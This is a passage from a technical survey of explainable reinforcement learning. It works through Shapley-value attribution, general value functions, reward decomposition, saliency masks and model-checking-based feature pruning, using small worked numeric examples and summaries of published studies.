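We added the last two rows as an illustration. Beechey and colleagues work only with the return and leave other outcomes to future research, but the calculation is the same. The scores in these rows are negative because seeing the sign lowers the risk of leaving the map. They are exactly −1/10 of the scores for the return because Shapley values are linear and the return is 9 minus 10 times the probability of leaving.

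At the first junction, where both routes are equally long, the choice of objective matters more. For the probability of turning right, the arrow scores 0.5 with agent A, and the two features score 0.25 each with agent B. For the return, both features score 0 with either agent. Suppose the left-hand route goes past a school, and the user wants to know what affects the probability of driving past it. With agent A, the arrow scores −0.5, so it has a large influence on this probability even though it has none on the return.

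Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return in SVERL with any measure of behaviour that the user can define. The scores would then show, for instance, how much seeing the distance to the car ahead adds to that measure. The four axioms still hold, since they don't depend on what v measures.

But as Rachum and colleagues point out, a feature can play a large part in how the environment behaves and still score 0 if it doesn't help the agent decide. This can happen with the fuel level in the driving example.

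### Conditional and marginal averaging

SVERL mainly uses conditional averaging, which fills in the hidden features with values from states that match the known features. Marginal averaging, which Janzing and colleagues recommend, takes those values from any state the agent visits.

In the road-sign example, agents A and B can be the same network under two kinds of averaging. Suppose a network follows the arrow, ignores the distance, and sees only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", equally often. If the arrow is hidden and "2 miles" stays visible, conditional averaging uses only the sign that fits, "left, 2 miles", so the agent turns left, as agent B does. Under marginal averaging, half the samples read "right, 2 miles", a sign that doesn't exist. The network turns right on those samples, so the agent guesses, as agent A does. The distance therefore scores 2.5 under conditional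 averaging and 0 under marginal averaging.

Suppose a second network reads only the distance and drives exactly the same route. Marginal averaging gives all the credit to the distance, while conditional averaging still gives each feature 2.5. Conditional scores can't distinguish networks that agree in every state the agent visits, but marginal scores can, and the difference between the networks would matter if someone turned the arrow round. However, marginal scores depend on the network's output for signs it has never encountered, which may be arbitrary.

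The nullity axiom doesn't determine which kind of Shapley value to use. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), both kinds satisfy the axiom for their own characteristic function, even though only the marginal kind guarantees that unused features get a value of 0.

People who use SHAP may not know whether they are getting conditional or marginal Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined v(C) as a conditional average, but according to *shapr* (2025), their estimation method computes a marginal one, which is known to be misleading when features depend strongly on one another. Marginal averages are easier to compute because they need only a sample of states. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated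 for different subsets of features. With an agent, that distribution also changes whenever the policy does. Causal Shapley values, which account for how features affect one another, are another option.

### Why SHAP on a value network explains predictions

Beechey and colleagues use a small grid to show why SHAP scores for a value network don't explain the return the agent gets. The best move is north in all four cells, and the return is 8 from the lower two and 9 from the upper two. An agent that can't see its coordinates still goes north, so from cell 1, in the lower row, it gets 8 whichever coordinates we hide. Both coordinates should therefore score 0 for their effect on the return.

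Shapley values for the estimated value of going north give a different answer. With both coordinates hidden, the average estimate is 8.5. Revealing the y-coordinate lowers it to 8, whether or not the x-coordinate is already known, so y scores −0.5. This correctly explains the estimate, because the trip from the lower row is longer. But 8.5 is an observer's best guess without knowing the row, and no agent in cell 1 ever gets that value.

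The same problem arises with any value network. It estimates the return of an agent that sees every feature, and averaging its outputs doesn't change what the agent does. More samples or a more accurate network won't help. To explain an outcome, we have to work out what the agent would do without the feature and then estimate the return of that behaviour. The same applies to a risk critic.

Prediction scores can still be useful. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, an agent may re-roll either or both of two dice, and the game has a 50% chance of ending after each decision. The agent wins if the dice add up to at least 10 when the game ends. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6 on the table, the 3 scores −0.22 for the predicted return and the 6 scores 0.23. Beechey and colleagues found that, in every state of the game, a die has a negative score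 if and only if the best policy re-rolls it. The scores therefore identify what the agent should change, but the game is unusually simple because the agent can change each feature directly without affecting the other.

### The cost, and an approximation

Exact Shapley values require computing v for every subset of features, and each v is an average over all states. The number of terms in one explanation therefore grows as 2^|F| × |S|, where |F| is the number of features and |S| the number of states. Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so it requires about 11 billion terms. Beechey and colleagues describe this as the feasible limit. A version of Mastermind with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states would require about 2 × 10²² terms.

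In November 2025, Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, presented FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate the scores. For behaviour, it works like this:

1. Pick a state that the agent has visited and a random subset of features to keep. Replace the others with a marker value that never occurs in a real state.
2. Train a network to predict the agent's action probabilities from the masked state. Many states look the same once masked, so the network can't get them all right. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts their average, which is v(C).
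3. Train a second network to output a score for every feature. For random subsets C, the scores of the features in C should add up to v(C) − v(∅). The method draws the subsets with frequencies that make the Shapley values the best fit.
4. Share any remaining gap equally among the features, so that the scores satisfy efficiency.

The marker value causes no problems here because this new network learns its meaning during training. Explaining outcomes requires one more network, which estimates the return for any state to be explained and any subset of known features. That network can learn from new runs or from the agent's stored experience.

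In a small Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, Beechey and Şimşek compared the results with exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the averaged policy, the outcomes and the final scores. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. This is a good result, but a squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which could swap two features with similar scores. An average over all states and features doesn't show how often this happens.

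They then trained the networks for behaviour on Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features. The largest game has thousands of times as many states as the smallest, yet in all three the first network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million updates and the second between 0.7 and 0.8 million. The method is therefore practical at this size. Its accuracy is uncertain, because nobody can compute the exact values for comparison and the second network may have learned to reproduce the first one's mistakes. In one position they examined, the recent guesses had the most influence on the agent's next guess and the unused rows had almost none, as one would expect.

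Beechey and Şimşek also removed the need for the first network. Whenever training needs v(C), the program draws one state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there. A single draw gives a very noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many updates. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and produced scores as accurate as those from training on exact values of v.

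Continuous features remain a problem because two Lunar Lander states almost never have exactly the same speed, so there may be no stored state that matches the known features. One would first have to learn a model of which states go together. Beechey and colleagues gave no worked example with continuous actions for the same reason.

### Certainty, copied policies and teammates

Several recent projects use Shapley values to explain something other than the return. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) explains the uncertainty of the return, measured by its variance. It splits the variance into a part that comes from missing features and a part that comes from chance in the environment. For an agent driving a car, a hidden fuel gauge would add to the first part and unpredictable traffic to the second. *EXPOSURE* also scores features by their influence on the agent's uncertainty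 about the features it can't see.

Farhadyar and colleagues' agent uses one network, built to work with missing features, both to choose actions and to compute the explanations. This largely removes the need to guess how the agent would act without a feature, but the method doesn't apply to an agent already trained in the usual way. In tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, they checked their scores against exact Shapley values and found the scores more accurate than those from alternative methods, for both the expected return and its uncertainty.

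Other work keeps the action as the objective. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran SHAP on the policies of Lunar Lander agents trained with three algorithms. Vertical velocity ranked first for all three. Height came next for two of them and horizontal position for the third. This is plausible, since an agent has to control its descent to land. However, the ranking measures each feature's influence on the choice of engine, not on the risk of crashing.

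For their two Atari games, Qian and colleagues ranked 16 features by their average absolute scores. The absolute value is necessary because, with conditional averaging, a feature's scores for an action average exactly 0 over the states that the agent visits, as Beechey and colleagues prove. In the road-sign example, the arrow scores 0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The Atari features are unnamed numbers that a network computes from the screen, so learning that feature 13 matters doesn't help anyone understand the agent.

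ReShap also trains readable copies of each policy, such as decision trees. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that used the SHAP scores to choose the training data. That version grouped states with similar scores into as many clusters as there were actions, and trained the copies on states at the borders between clusters. ReShap instead trains them on every state the agent visited. A copy that plays well is therefore no evidence that the SHAP scores are right, because ReShap didn't use the scores to train it.

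The copies do illustrate a mistake that Beechey and colleagues found in earlier uses of SHAP, which is to average the numbers that label actions. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so averaging "left" and "right" gives "main". Qian and colleagues tried copies that predict the action number by linear regression and round the result, and all of them failed badly in Lunar Lander, with returns between −258% and −1,471% of the original agent's. Averaging the probability of each action separately avoids the problem.

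In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) give credit to the members of a team instead of to features. An agent earns credit if its action makes its teammates more certain about what to do. Certainty is the logarithm of the number of available actions, minus the entropy of the policy. With four actions, this is 0 bits if all four are equally likely, 1 bit if the choice is between two equally likely ones, and 2 bits if the agent is sure. For example, one agent might open a lock so that another can take a shorter path. If this makes the second agent more certain of its route, the first gets credit, without reference to reward.

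In a game where agents have to gather around the same apple, certainty and the estimated return rose together. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain of what to do when predators approached, presumably to run away, but its expected reward fell. Certainty is therefore a separate objective and can't always be used to measure success. Selmonaj and colleagues average over the orders in which the agents can act, as Shapley values do, but they compare the situation before and after an action instead of with and without a player, so the four axioms don't automatically hold.

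### How unique are the scores?

Shapley values are provably the only scores that satisfy the axioms for a given characteristic function. This is the main argument for using them over saliency maps and similar methods, but someone must first choose the function. In (L,2), the arrow's score is 5 for agent A and 2.5 for agent B. Each is the unique Shapley value for its game, and the same network can produce either one, depending on the kind of averaging.

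The scores also depend on how long the features stay hidden. In the L-shaped corridor, SVERL hides the coordinates every time the agent is in cell 1. If we hide them only for the first move and the agent walks into the wall, it then sees its position and goes east. The return is therefore 5.14 instead of 0 with both coordinates hidden, and 5.33 instead of 4 with only y known. The scores become 0.76 for x and 0.10 for y, so x has eight times the influence of y, compared with twice under SVERL's rule. Neither rule violates an axiom. Hiding the coordinates once seems better for explaining the present decision, and hiding them every time seems better for explaining how the agent handles that cell in general.

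The scale of the objective can even change how features rank. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared the scores for a model's probability, its log odds (the logit) and the yes-or-no decision based on that probability. Switching between these outputs could change the sign of a feature's score and which feature was most important.

In an invented example, a car's radar ranks above the wet road when the log odds of braking are explained, but below it when the probability is explained. The log odds are currently 0, which is a probability of 0.5. The radar is working, as it is 90% of the time, and the road is wet, as it is half the time, independently of the radar. A failed radar would lower the log odds by 10, and a dry road would lower them by 1. For the log odds, the radar scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the wet road 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For the probability, the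 radar scores 0.04 and the wet road 0.11. The probability can't fall below 0, so a drop of 10 in the log odds lowers it by just under 0.5. The probability is the better choice for a user who wants to know how often the car will brake.

One can also question the axioms. Beechey and colleagues mention Banzhaf values as an alternative, which take a plain average of what a player adds to each subset of the other players, without weighting by the orders of arrival. In the parliament, each party turns defeat into victory for two of the four subsets of the other parties, so each has a Banzhaf value of ½. These values add up to 1.5 instead of 1, the value of passing the law, so they violate efficiency. That is a serious fault if the scores are supposed to divide up a total, but it matters much less if they are only used for ranking. The two methods always rank two or three features in the same order,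 but they can disagree when there are four or more, and efficiency alone is a weak reason to prefer the Shapley order.

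## Explaining predictions of a chosen quantity

Gradients, LIME and Shapley values all require an objective that a computer can evaluate in any state. The policy network supplies the probability of braking, for example, but nothing in an ordinary agent predicts how long the cart in Cart Pole will stay near the edge of its track. Someone first has to build a predictor of that quantity, and whether its predictions explain the agent depends on how the predictor and the agent are connected.

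### General value functions

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, gave such predictions the form of a general value function, which is an action value with any signal c in place of the reward:

q(s, a) = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …]

E is the average under the policy. For predicting the time spent near the edge, c is 1 when the cart is within half a metre of either end of the track and 0 otherwise.

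Discounting has the same effect as stopping the count with a constant probability of 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, the function predicts the number of steps near the edge over a stretch that lasts ten steps on average. Sutton and colleagues also let the probability of stopping depend on the state. If c is always 1 and the count stops only when a game ends, the function predicts how many more moves the game will last.

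A network can learn q from experience, as the risk critic described earlier does. After each step, training moves the network's prediction towards the signal just received plus γ times its prediction for the next state. Any of the earlier methods can then rank the state features. Suppose the network predicts that the cart will spend 2.0 steps near the edge. If moving the cart a typical distance to the right raises the prediction to 2.6, and a typical increase in speed raises it to 3.1, speed ranks above position for this objective.

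A single discounted sum doesn't show when events happen. With γ = 0.9, a cart that spends only the next three steps near the edge has a discounted sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A cart that stays clear for ten steps and then remains near the edge permanently has a sum of 3.49. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts the signal separately for each future step. If the signal marks an event, each prediction is the probability of the event at that step. The predictions must end after some number of steps H, but for signals between −1 and 1 the omitted steps change the discounted sum by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), or 0.42 for γ = 0.9 and H = 30.

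A low measured error doesn't guarantee a useful prediction. *What's a good prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) compares two predictions of a signal that switches between 0 and 1. One rises shortly before the signal does, as it should. The other repeats the signal's last value, yet has the lower error. The paper found a similar result in a Minecraft world, when predicting whether the agent could touch a wall. A single constant, adjusted throughout training, had a lower estimated error than a prediction that used the pixels. An attribution method would give every pixel a score of 0 for the constant, even though an agent needs to see the wall to know that it is there.

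### Embedded self-predictions

A separately trained prediction need not have anything to do with the agent's choices. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, build an agent that can choose only by means of its predictions:

1. The designer picks signals that people understand. For Lunar Lander they include changes in velocity, tilt and distance to the pad, the use of each type of engine, and a safe landing.
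2. A prediction network estimates the discounted future sum of each signal for every action.
3. A combining network turns these sums into one action value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.
4. Training adjusts the prediction network only to make the sums accurate, and the combining network only to make the action values accurate. The sums therefore keep their meaning and don't become a code for something else.

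The predictions are about the agent's own policy, which depends on those predictions. Lin and colleagues prove that a tabular version still converges to the best policy if the signals carry enough information.

The method explains why the agent prefers one action to another by applying integrated gradients to the combining network, with the rejected action's predictions as the baseline. This resolves the difficulty of choosing a baseline, because the user wants a comparison with the rejected action. In an invented example, the combining network could multiply the predicted chance of a safe landing by the predicted fuel left.

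| Action | Chance of landing | Fuel left | Action value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main engine | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |

Along the straight line between the two rows, the average slope for the chance of landing is 5, which is the average fuel, and the average slope for fuel is 0.7, which is the average chance of landing. The chance of landing therefore contributes 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, and fuel contributes 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4. These add up to the difference of 0.6.

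The list gets long when there are many signals, so Lin and colleagues highlight a minimal sufficient set, the smallest group of positive contributions that outweighs all the negative ones. In the table, landing alone is enough. If the contributions were 4, 3, 1, −2 and −3, the negative ones would total −5, and the set would contain the 4 and the 3.

Lin and colleagues tested the design on Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Tug of War, a two-player strategy game that they built in StarCraft 2. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, their agents were statistically indistinguishable from ordinary DQN agents over ten training runs. In Tug of War, the agent with 17 signals won nearly 100% of its games. A DQN agent with the same architecture, but not trained to give the 17 numbers in the middle a meaning, consistently failed to learn. The researchers checked the predictions by simulating the policy from test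 states and measuring the true sums. The errors were small by the end of training.

Some of the explanations matched common sense. When the lander was falling fast and spinning clockwise, the agent preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing, mostly because of the predicted velocity. Others exposed faults, as when the cart was near the right end of the track and the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. The researchers then multiplied all four state features by −1, which put the cart near the left end. The agent still pushed left, towards the edge, and the reason in the explanation was now keeping the pole upright.

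In a game of Tug of War that the agent lost, it had 1,500 minerals to spend on defending its bottom lane but bought only one building there. The largest contribution to this choice came from damage it expected to inflict later in the top lane. The agent had probably never lost to this kind of attack on its bottom lane in training.

These are selected cases, and Lin and colleagues left user tests to future work. In the mirrored Cart Pole state, the wrong push reveals the fault without any explanation. The explanation also shows that the pole's angle outweighed the boundary, which suggests that more training near the left edge might help.

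The method ranks predictions about the future, not features of the present state. "Velocity" in the Lunar Lander explanation means the predicted change in velocity from now on, which may depend on the craft's present speed, height and tilt. Finding out which of these matters requires a second attribution step, which ranks the state features by their influence on the difference in one prediction between the two actions, such as the 0.4 for landing in the table. This step might show that the main engine improves the chance of landing because the craft is falling fast.

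### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the signals are parts of the reward and the combining function adds them up. The action value is then the sum of one action value for each part. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the Lunar Lander reward into eight parts, such as the penalties for crashing, using fuel and moving at high speed. They explain why the agent prefers one action to another by the difference between the two actions' values for each part. The split requires access to the reward function, but it can be automated. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a reward function's code as named components.

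The parts can be wrong even when they are named correctly. In an earlier training method called HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture), each part learns as if the agent will afterwards maximise that part alone. Suppose gold worth 10 lies one step to the left, treasure worth 15 lies one step up, taking either ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. Walking into a wall leaves both within reach, so HRA values that move at 9.9 for gold plus 14.85 for treasure, or 24.75. Taking the treasure is worth only 15, so the agent keeps walking into the wall and gets nothing.

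Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world where they could compute the exact values. The HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into the wall until the episode ended. Their method finds the action with the highest total value and updates every part for that action. Its parts came close to the exact values, while HRA's remained far off.

They add that HRA's parts can misrepresent its policy even when the agent performs well. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes explanations based on HRA and a check that HRA agents learn about as well as agents trained without decomposition. That check can't detect whether the parts misrepresent the policy.

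In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used SARSA to train an agent for a simple strategy game. SARSA learns the value of a policy that still makes random exploratory moves. The finished agent didn't seem to attack friendly units unless it had no other option, but it predicted heavy penalties for harming them even when it attacked enemies. These predictions matched how the agent behaved while exploring during training, rather than how it behaved afterwards.

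Anderson and colleagues also took the second attribution step by changing one property of an object, such as its size or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measuring the effect on the action value for each part of the reward. In a study with 124 people, those who saw both saliency maps of these effects and bars for the parts of the reward described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Only eight people noticed the exaggerated penalties, and all eight had seen the bars.

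With a linear method such as Shapley values, a feature's scores for the parts of the action value add up to its score for the total. Scoring the parts separately can reveal influences that cancel in the total. Suppose extra height scores +5 for the landing bonus, because it leaves time to straighten up, and −5 for fuel, because the descent takes longer. Height then scores 0 for the total action value, although it matters for both parts.

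### A saliency map that fell on the scoreboard

In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher and earns 0.8 for hitting it and 0.15 for filling a hole. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows a saliency map for the part of the action value that comes from filling holes, in a state where the agent had just filled one. The map was made with Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from the gradients at a network's convolutional layers, and it highlighted the scoreboard. Lu and colleagues call this a causal fallacy, because the score changes as a result of the reward and doesn't cause it.

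The map may still describe the network correctly, because the score can help predict future reward, as it seemed to in the earlier Atari benchmark. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports a similar effect in Crafter, a survival game. Changing only the agent's inventory strongly affected the value estimate, apparently because the inventory indicates progress in a game with a finite amount of reward. One could test whether the Gopher network depends on the score by altering the score display and recomputing the value.

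As a first remedy, Lu and colleagues also trained the agent to predict its immediate reward of each type, and drew maps for those predictions. The maps highlighted part of the ground and the farmer, which is more relevant but not very precise. The agent's score in the game fell by 7.62%. This remedy also changes the objective from all future reward to the reward for one step, so it can't explain actions taken for later reward.

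R-Mask, the researchers' main method, learns a mask for each type of reward. The part of the state left visible must be enough to predict that reward, and penalties keep the masks small and separate. The agent chose the same action from the masked state as from the full one 84.58% of the time in Gopher and 65.75% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man. Removing the penalties raised agreement in Ms. Pac-Man to 88.16%, but the masks then covered far more of the state (0.932 on the researchers' measure, up from 0.435). The small masks in Ms. Pac-Man evidently left out information the agent needed.

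The R-Mask maps contain fewer irrelevant objects, but they are not independent evidence that the scoreboard is irrelevant, because Lu and colleagues classify displayed scores as non-causal in advance. They then train the network to produce the same internal representation when such features change.

### Saliency by inferred purpose

In *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2023) draw a separate map for each purpose an action might have. They label actions automatically using two numbers, the gain and the amount of change. The gain is a weighted sum of the reward and the rise in the estimated state value. The amount of change measures how much the screen differs after the action. Each number counts as high if it is at least the average for a random sample of recent actions.

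| | Small change | Large change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High gain | Self-improvement | Breakout |
| Low gain | Hovering | Prospect |

A network called the Reasoner learns to predict the label from the difference between the screens before and after the action. Grad-CAM then shows which parts of the screen support each label. In one frame of Super Mario Bros, the Reasoner predicted "breakout" and Grad-CAM highlighted a mushroom, while the blur method also highlighted a cloud.

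The maps are easier to read, but they explain the Reasoner's classification. The policy never uses the Reasoner, whose input includes the next screen, which the policy couldn't have seen when it chose the action. The labels also categorize results, and an agent can gain a lot by accident. The labels still help describe behaviour. When Guo and colleagues made the policy more random, the share of "breakout" labels fell and the share of "hovering" labels rose. In a failed run, the labels fluctuated strongly before the failure.

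### Should a mask preserve actions or rewards?

Researchers disagree about what should stay the same about an agent when a mask hides most of the screen. Most methods train the mask so that the agent still chooses the same action. Yang and colleagues train it so that the agent still gets the same reward, because they consider reward the agent's real goal.

Explaining the reward is harder because it comes from the environment, which supplies no gradient, so the masking network is trained by reinforcement learning. Its score is higher the closer the reward from the masked screen is to the reward from the full screen, minus a penalty for the size of the mask. The basic version compares only the next reward, and a longer version compares the sum of rewards over K steps.

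The best evidence for this approach comes from Duckietown, a driving simulator. A mask trained to match actions highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line, while the mask for rewards highlighted mainly the right line. When Yang and colleagues removed one line at a time, the agent's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right line. They also trained a mask to match actions using reinforcement learning, as they had for the reward mask, and it still highlighted the yellow line. The difference therefore comes from what the mask has to preserve rather than how it is trained.

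However, the removal test measures return, so it favours a mask that preserves reward. When the researchers compared actions instead, the masked agent matched the original agent less closely without the yellow line and more closely with two extra yellow lines. The line therefore helps to reproduce the exact steering, even if the car can stay on the road without it.

Yang and colleagues also retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line, and a mask for its actions still highlighted the line. They conclude that the highlight must be irrelevant, but a network can respond to something it never saw in training. The better test is whether adding the line changes the agent's steering.

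Agents that saw only the highlighted areas scored about the same with the reward mask as with the action mask, so game scores don't show which mask is better. The averages were 2,802 points with the reward mask and 2,755 with the action mask in Enduro, and 738 and 740 in Space Invaders. Agents scored much lower with the blur and gradient maps in both games, but those maps weren't trained to work as masks.

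A mask chosen to match rewards can also hide the features that determine an action. At the first junction in Beechey and colleagues' road-sign example, both routes are equally long, so such a mask can hide the arrow that determines which way the car turns. In a game that gives no reward until the end, a mask that hides every feature still matches the next reward exactly in almost every state.

Yang and colleagues accept that matching actions helps users predict what the agent will do, and they describe the features found by matching rewards as a "safety boundary". I think the choice between matching actions and matching rewards should depend on the user's question. The same training could match any other measurable signal instead of the reward, such as the number of steps near the edge.

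### When a prediction explains the agent

A prediction can help explain why the agent chose an action only if it influenced that choice. It can help explain what will happen as a result only if it is accurate for the policy the agent will follow.

In the lost game of Tug of War, the forecast for the top lane was too optimistic, but it explains the agent's mistake because it determined the agent's choice. By contrast, an accurate predictor of whether the driving agent will run out of fuel explains that risk but not why the agent brakes.

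Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, also tie predictions to the agent, by updating a "belief map" from the same experience the agent uses to learn its action values. The map holds the expected discounted number of future visits to every state and action. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding up the results gives the action value. Adding up the entries for positions near the edge would give the predicted time there. The match with the action values is exact for tables that start at zero, but is not guaranteed for neural networks.

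Yau and colleagues argue that one can't reconstruct these futures from the action values afterwards. If two routes both earn 2, a value of 2 could come from either. Running the trained agent in a simulator shows which route it takes, but not which futures shaped its values in training. They trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map exaggerated the chance of going bust after another card, and the agent stopped drawing too early. A simulation would have shown the true chance of going bust, not the exaggerated estimate that explains why the agent stopped early.

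Predictions must also be accurate for actions the agent rejects, because comparing two actions relies on the predictions for both. A trained agent rarely takes the rejected action, so it collects little experience of what follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that training must include enough exploration for this reason, and Lin and colleagues checked their predictions for every action in the test states. An error averaged over only the actions the agent normally takes can be low even if the predictions for the alternatives are poor.

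## Removing a feature and checking a stated property

If a task is small and all its transition probabilities are specified, a program can compute the objective instead of learning to predict it. This is a use of probabilistic model checking, a field of formal modelling and analysis. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys 25 years of the field's applications. To rank features, one removes each input to the agent's network in turn and recomputes the objective.

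### Writing the objective as a formula

The user states the objective in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its formulas combine labels, such as "empty" for every state with an empty tank, with operators that refer to time:

- F empty: the tank is empty at some point, now or later.
- F≤200 empty: this happens within 200 steps.
- a U b: a holds at every step until b does.

P=?[F empty] then asks for the probability of ever running out of fuel, and P<0.05[F empty] asks whether it is below 5%.

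The "until" operator can distinguish between ways the same failure can happen. *COOL-MC* uses it to compute the probability that the platelet agent's stock runs out within 200 steps without first falling below five units. This probability is 1.5%, compared with 2.9% for all stockouts, so about half of stockouts would come without a warning period of low stock.

### Computing it on the induced Markov chain

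A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open. Fixing the policy settles that choice, so each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. The result is the induced Markov chain. COOL-MC is also the name of the software behind these studies, which the original *COOL-MC* paper introduced in 2022. It builds the chain as follows:

1. Start in the initial state and run the policy's network to get an action.
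2. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
3. Do the same for each new state until no more appear.
4. Pass the chain to Storm, a model checker.

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) defines the value of a property as the total probability of all the paths that satisfy it. There can be infinitely many such paths, so a model checker solves equations instead of listing them. Let x(s) be the probability of ever running out of fuel from state s. It is 1 if the tank is already empty and 0 if it can never become empty. In every other state,

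x(s) = Σ p(s′|s, π(s)) × x(s′)

where π(s) is the policy's action. With a deadline, the checker starts with 1 in the empty states and 0 elsewhere, and applies the equation once for each step allowed. The answer is exact for the model, apart from numerical rounding, because it doesn't depend on a sample of runs.

The basic method assumes a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends it to policies that choose actions at random.

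### Cutting an input

Feature pruning, the method Gross and Spieker applied to the taxi agent, has four steps:

1. Build the chain and compute the property.
2. Set to zero all the weights that connect one feature to the network's first layer.
3. Rebuild the chain, since the altered policy may visit different states, and recompute the property.
4. Take the difference as the feature's importance for that property.

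Setting a feature's weights to zero has the same effect as a reading of 0 for that feature in every state, whereas the Shapley methods average over a hidden feature's possible values.

A three-state version of the can-collecting robot shows how the score depends on the property. The battery is high, low or flat, and a flat battery ends the run. The robot's only state feature is a warning light, which reads 1 if the battery is low and 0 otherwise. The robot recharges if the light reads 1 and searches if it reads 0. As before, recharging makes the battery high, and a search lowers the charge by one level half the time.

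With the light's input cut, the robot always searches. Starting from a high battery, the results are:

| Property | Light connected | Light cut | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery low within three steps | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Battery flat within three steps | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot searches until the battery first gets low, with or without the light, so the first probability is 1 − 0.5³ in both cases. For the second, the equation gives the following values with the light cut:

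| Steps allowed | Flat, starting from low | Flat, starting from high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Each entry is the average of the values for the two possible next states with one step fewer. The 0.5 at the bottom right, for example, is the average of 0.25 and 0.75.

### Permutation and gradient rankings

The COOL-MC studies also rank features by their influence on the action. To measure permutation importance, the program replaces one feature's value in a state with values from other states and counts how often the policy's action changes. It then labels the state with the feature whose replacement changes the action most often. These labels can appear in formulas, such as one for the probability of reaching a state in which the oldest stock is the most important feature.

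The gradient ranking uses the absolute slope of the policy's output with respect to each feature, averaged over the states in the chain.

Pruning measures a feature's influence on the chosen property, but it changes the whole policy. Permutation can score the feature in a single state, though only by its influence on the action, so the two methods can give different results. For example, when the robot's battery is high, a false light reading of 1 makes it recharge instead of search. The light therefore influences the action in this state, but the change can't run the battery flat.

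### A local score for the property

A score that is both local and about the property would alter the reading in one state, once, and let the agent continue normally. Let V(s) and Q(s,a) be the policy's state and action values, with the probability of the property in place of the expected return. If replacement reading r has probability w(r), the score is

Σ w(r) × Q(s, action for reading r) − V(s)

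In the robot example, the property that the battery ever runs flat has probability 0 under the normal policy. If the light's reading is replaced with 0 or 1 with equal chance, the robot searches half the time on a low battery, and half of those searches run the battery flat, so the light scores 0.25. On a high battery, the light scores 0. Pruning gives the light a score of 1 from the same high battery, because a robot that never sees the light will eventually run flat.

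Most of what this score requires already exists. The model checker computes V for all states in the chain, and the 2022 paper maps these values for an agent crossing a frozen lake. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) computes a value for every action in every state as a reference for grading explanations written by language models. These values assume the best possible behaviour after the action, so a local score would have to use the agent's own behaviour instead. The program would also have to extend the chain, because an altered reading can trigger an action that leads to states the normal policy never visits. The user would still have to choose the replacement readings.

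To measure the effect of a real change in the world instead, one would compare V in two states that differ in that feature.

### The taxi study

In their 2024 study, Gross and Spieker removed one input in each of five tasks. In the taxi task, an agent has to complete two passenger trips without running out of fuel. The version in the 2022 paper has 8,576 states, and one trained policy reaches only 252 of them. Removing the passenger's x-coordinate left the probability of completing both trips at 1. In a task about avoiding moving obstacles, removing the agent's x-coordinate lowered the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In the other three tasks, the probability changed by at most 0.01.

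These results show that some inputs matter and others may not, but removing one feature per task isn't enough to rank them. The passenger's position could still matter in the taxi task, because the policy may need only the y-coordinate. Testing this would require removing both coordinates.

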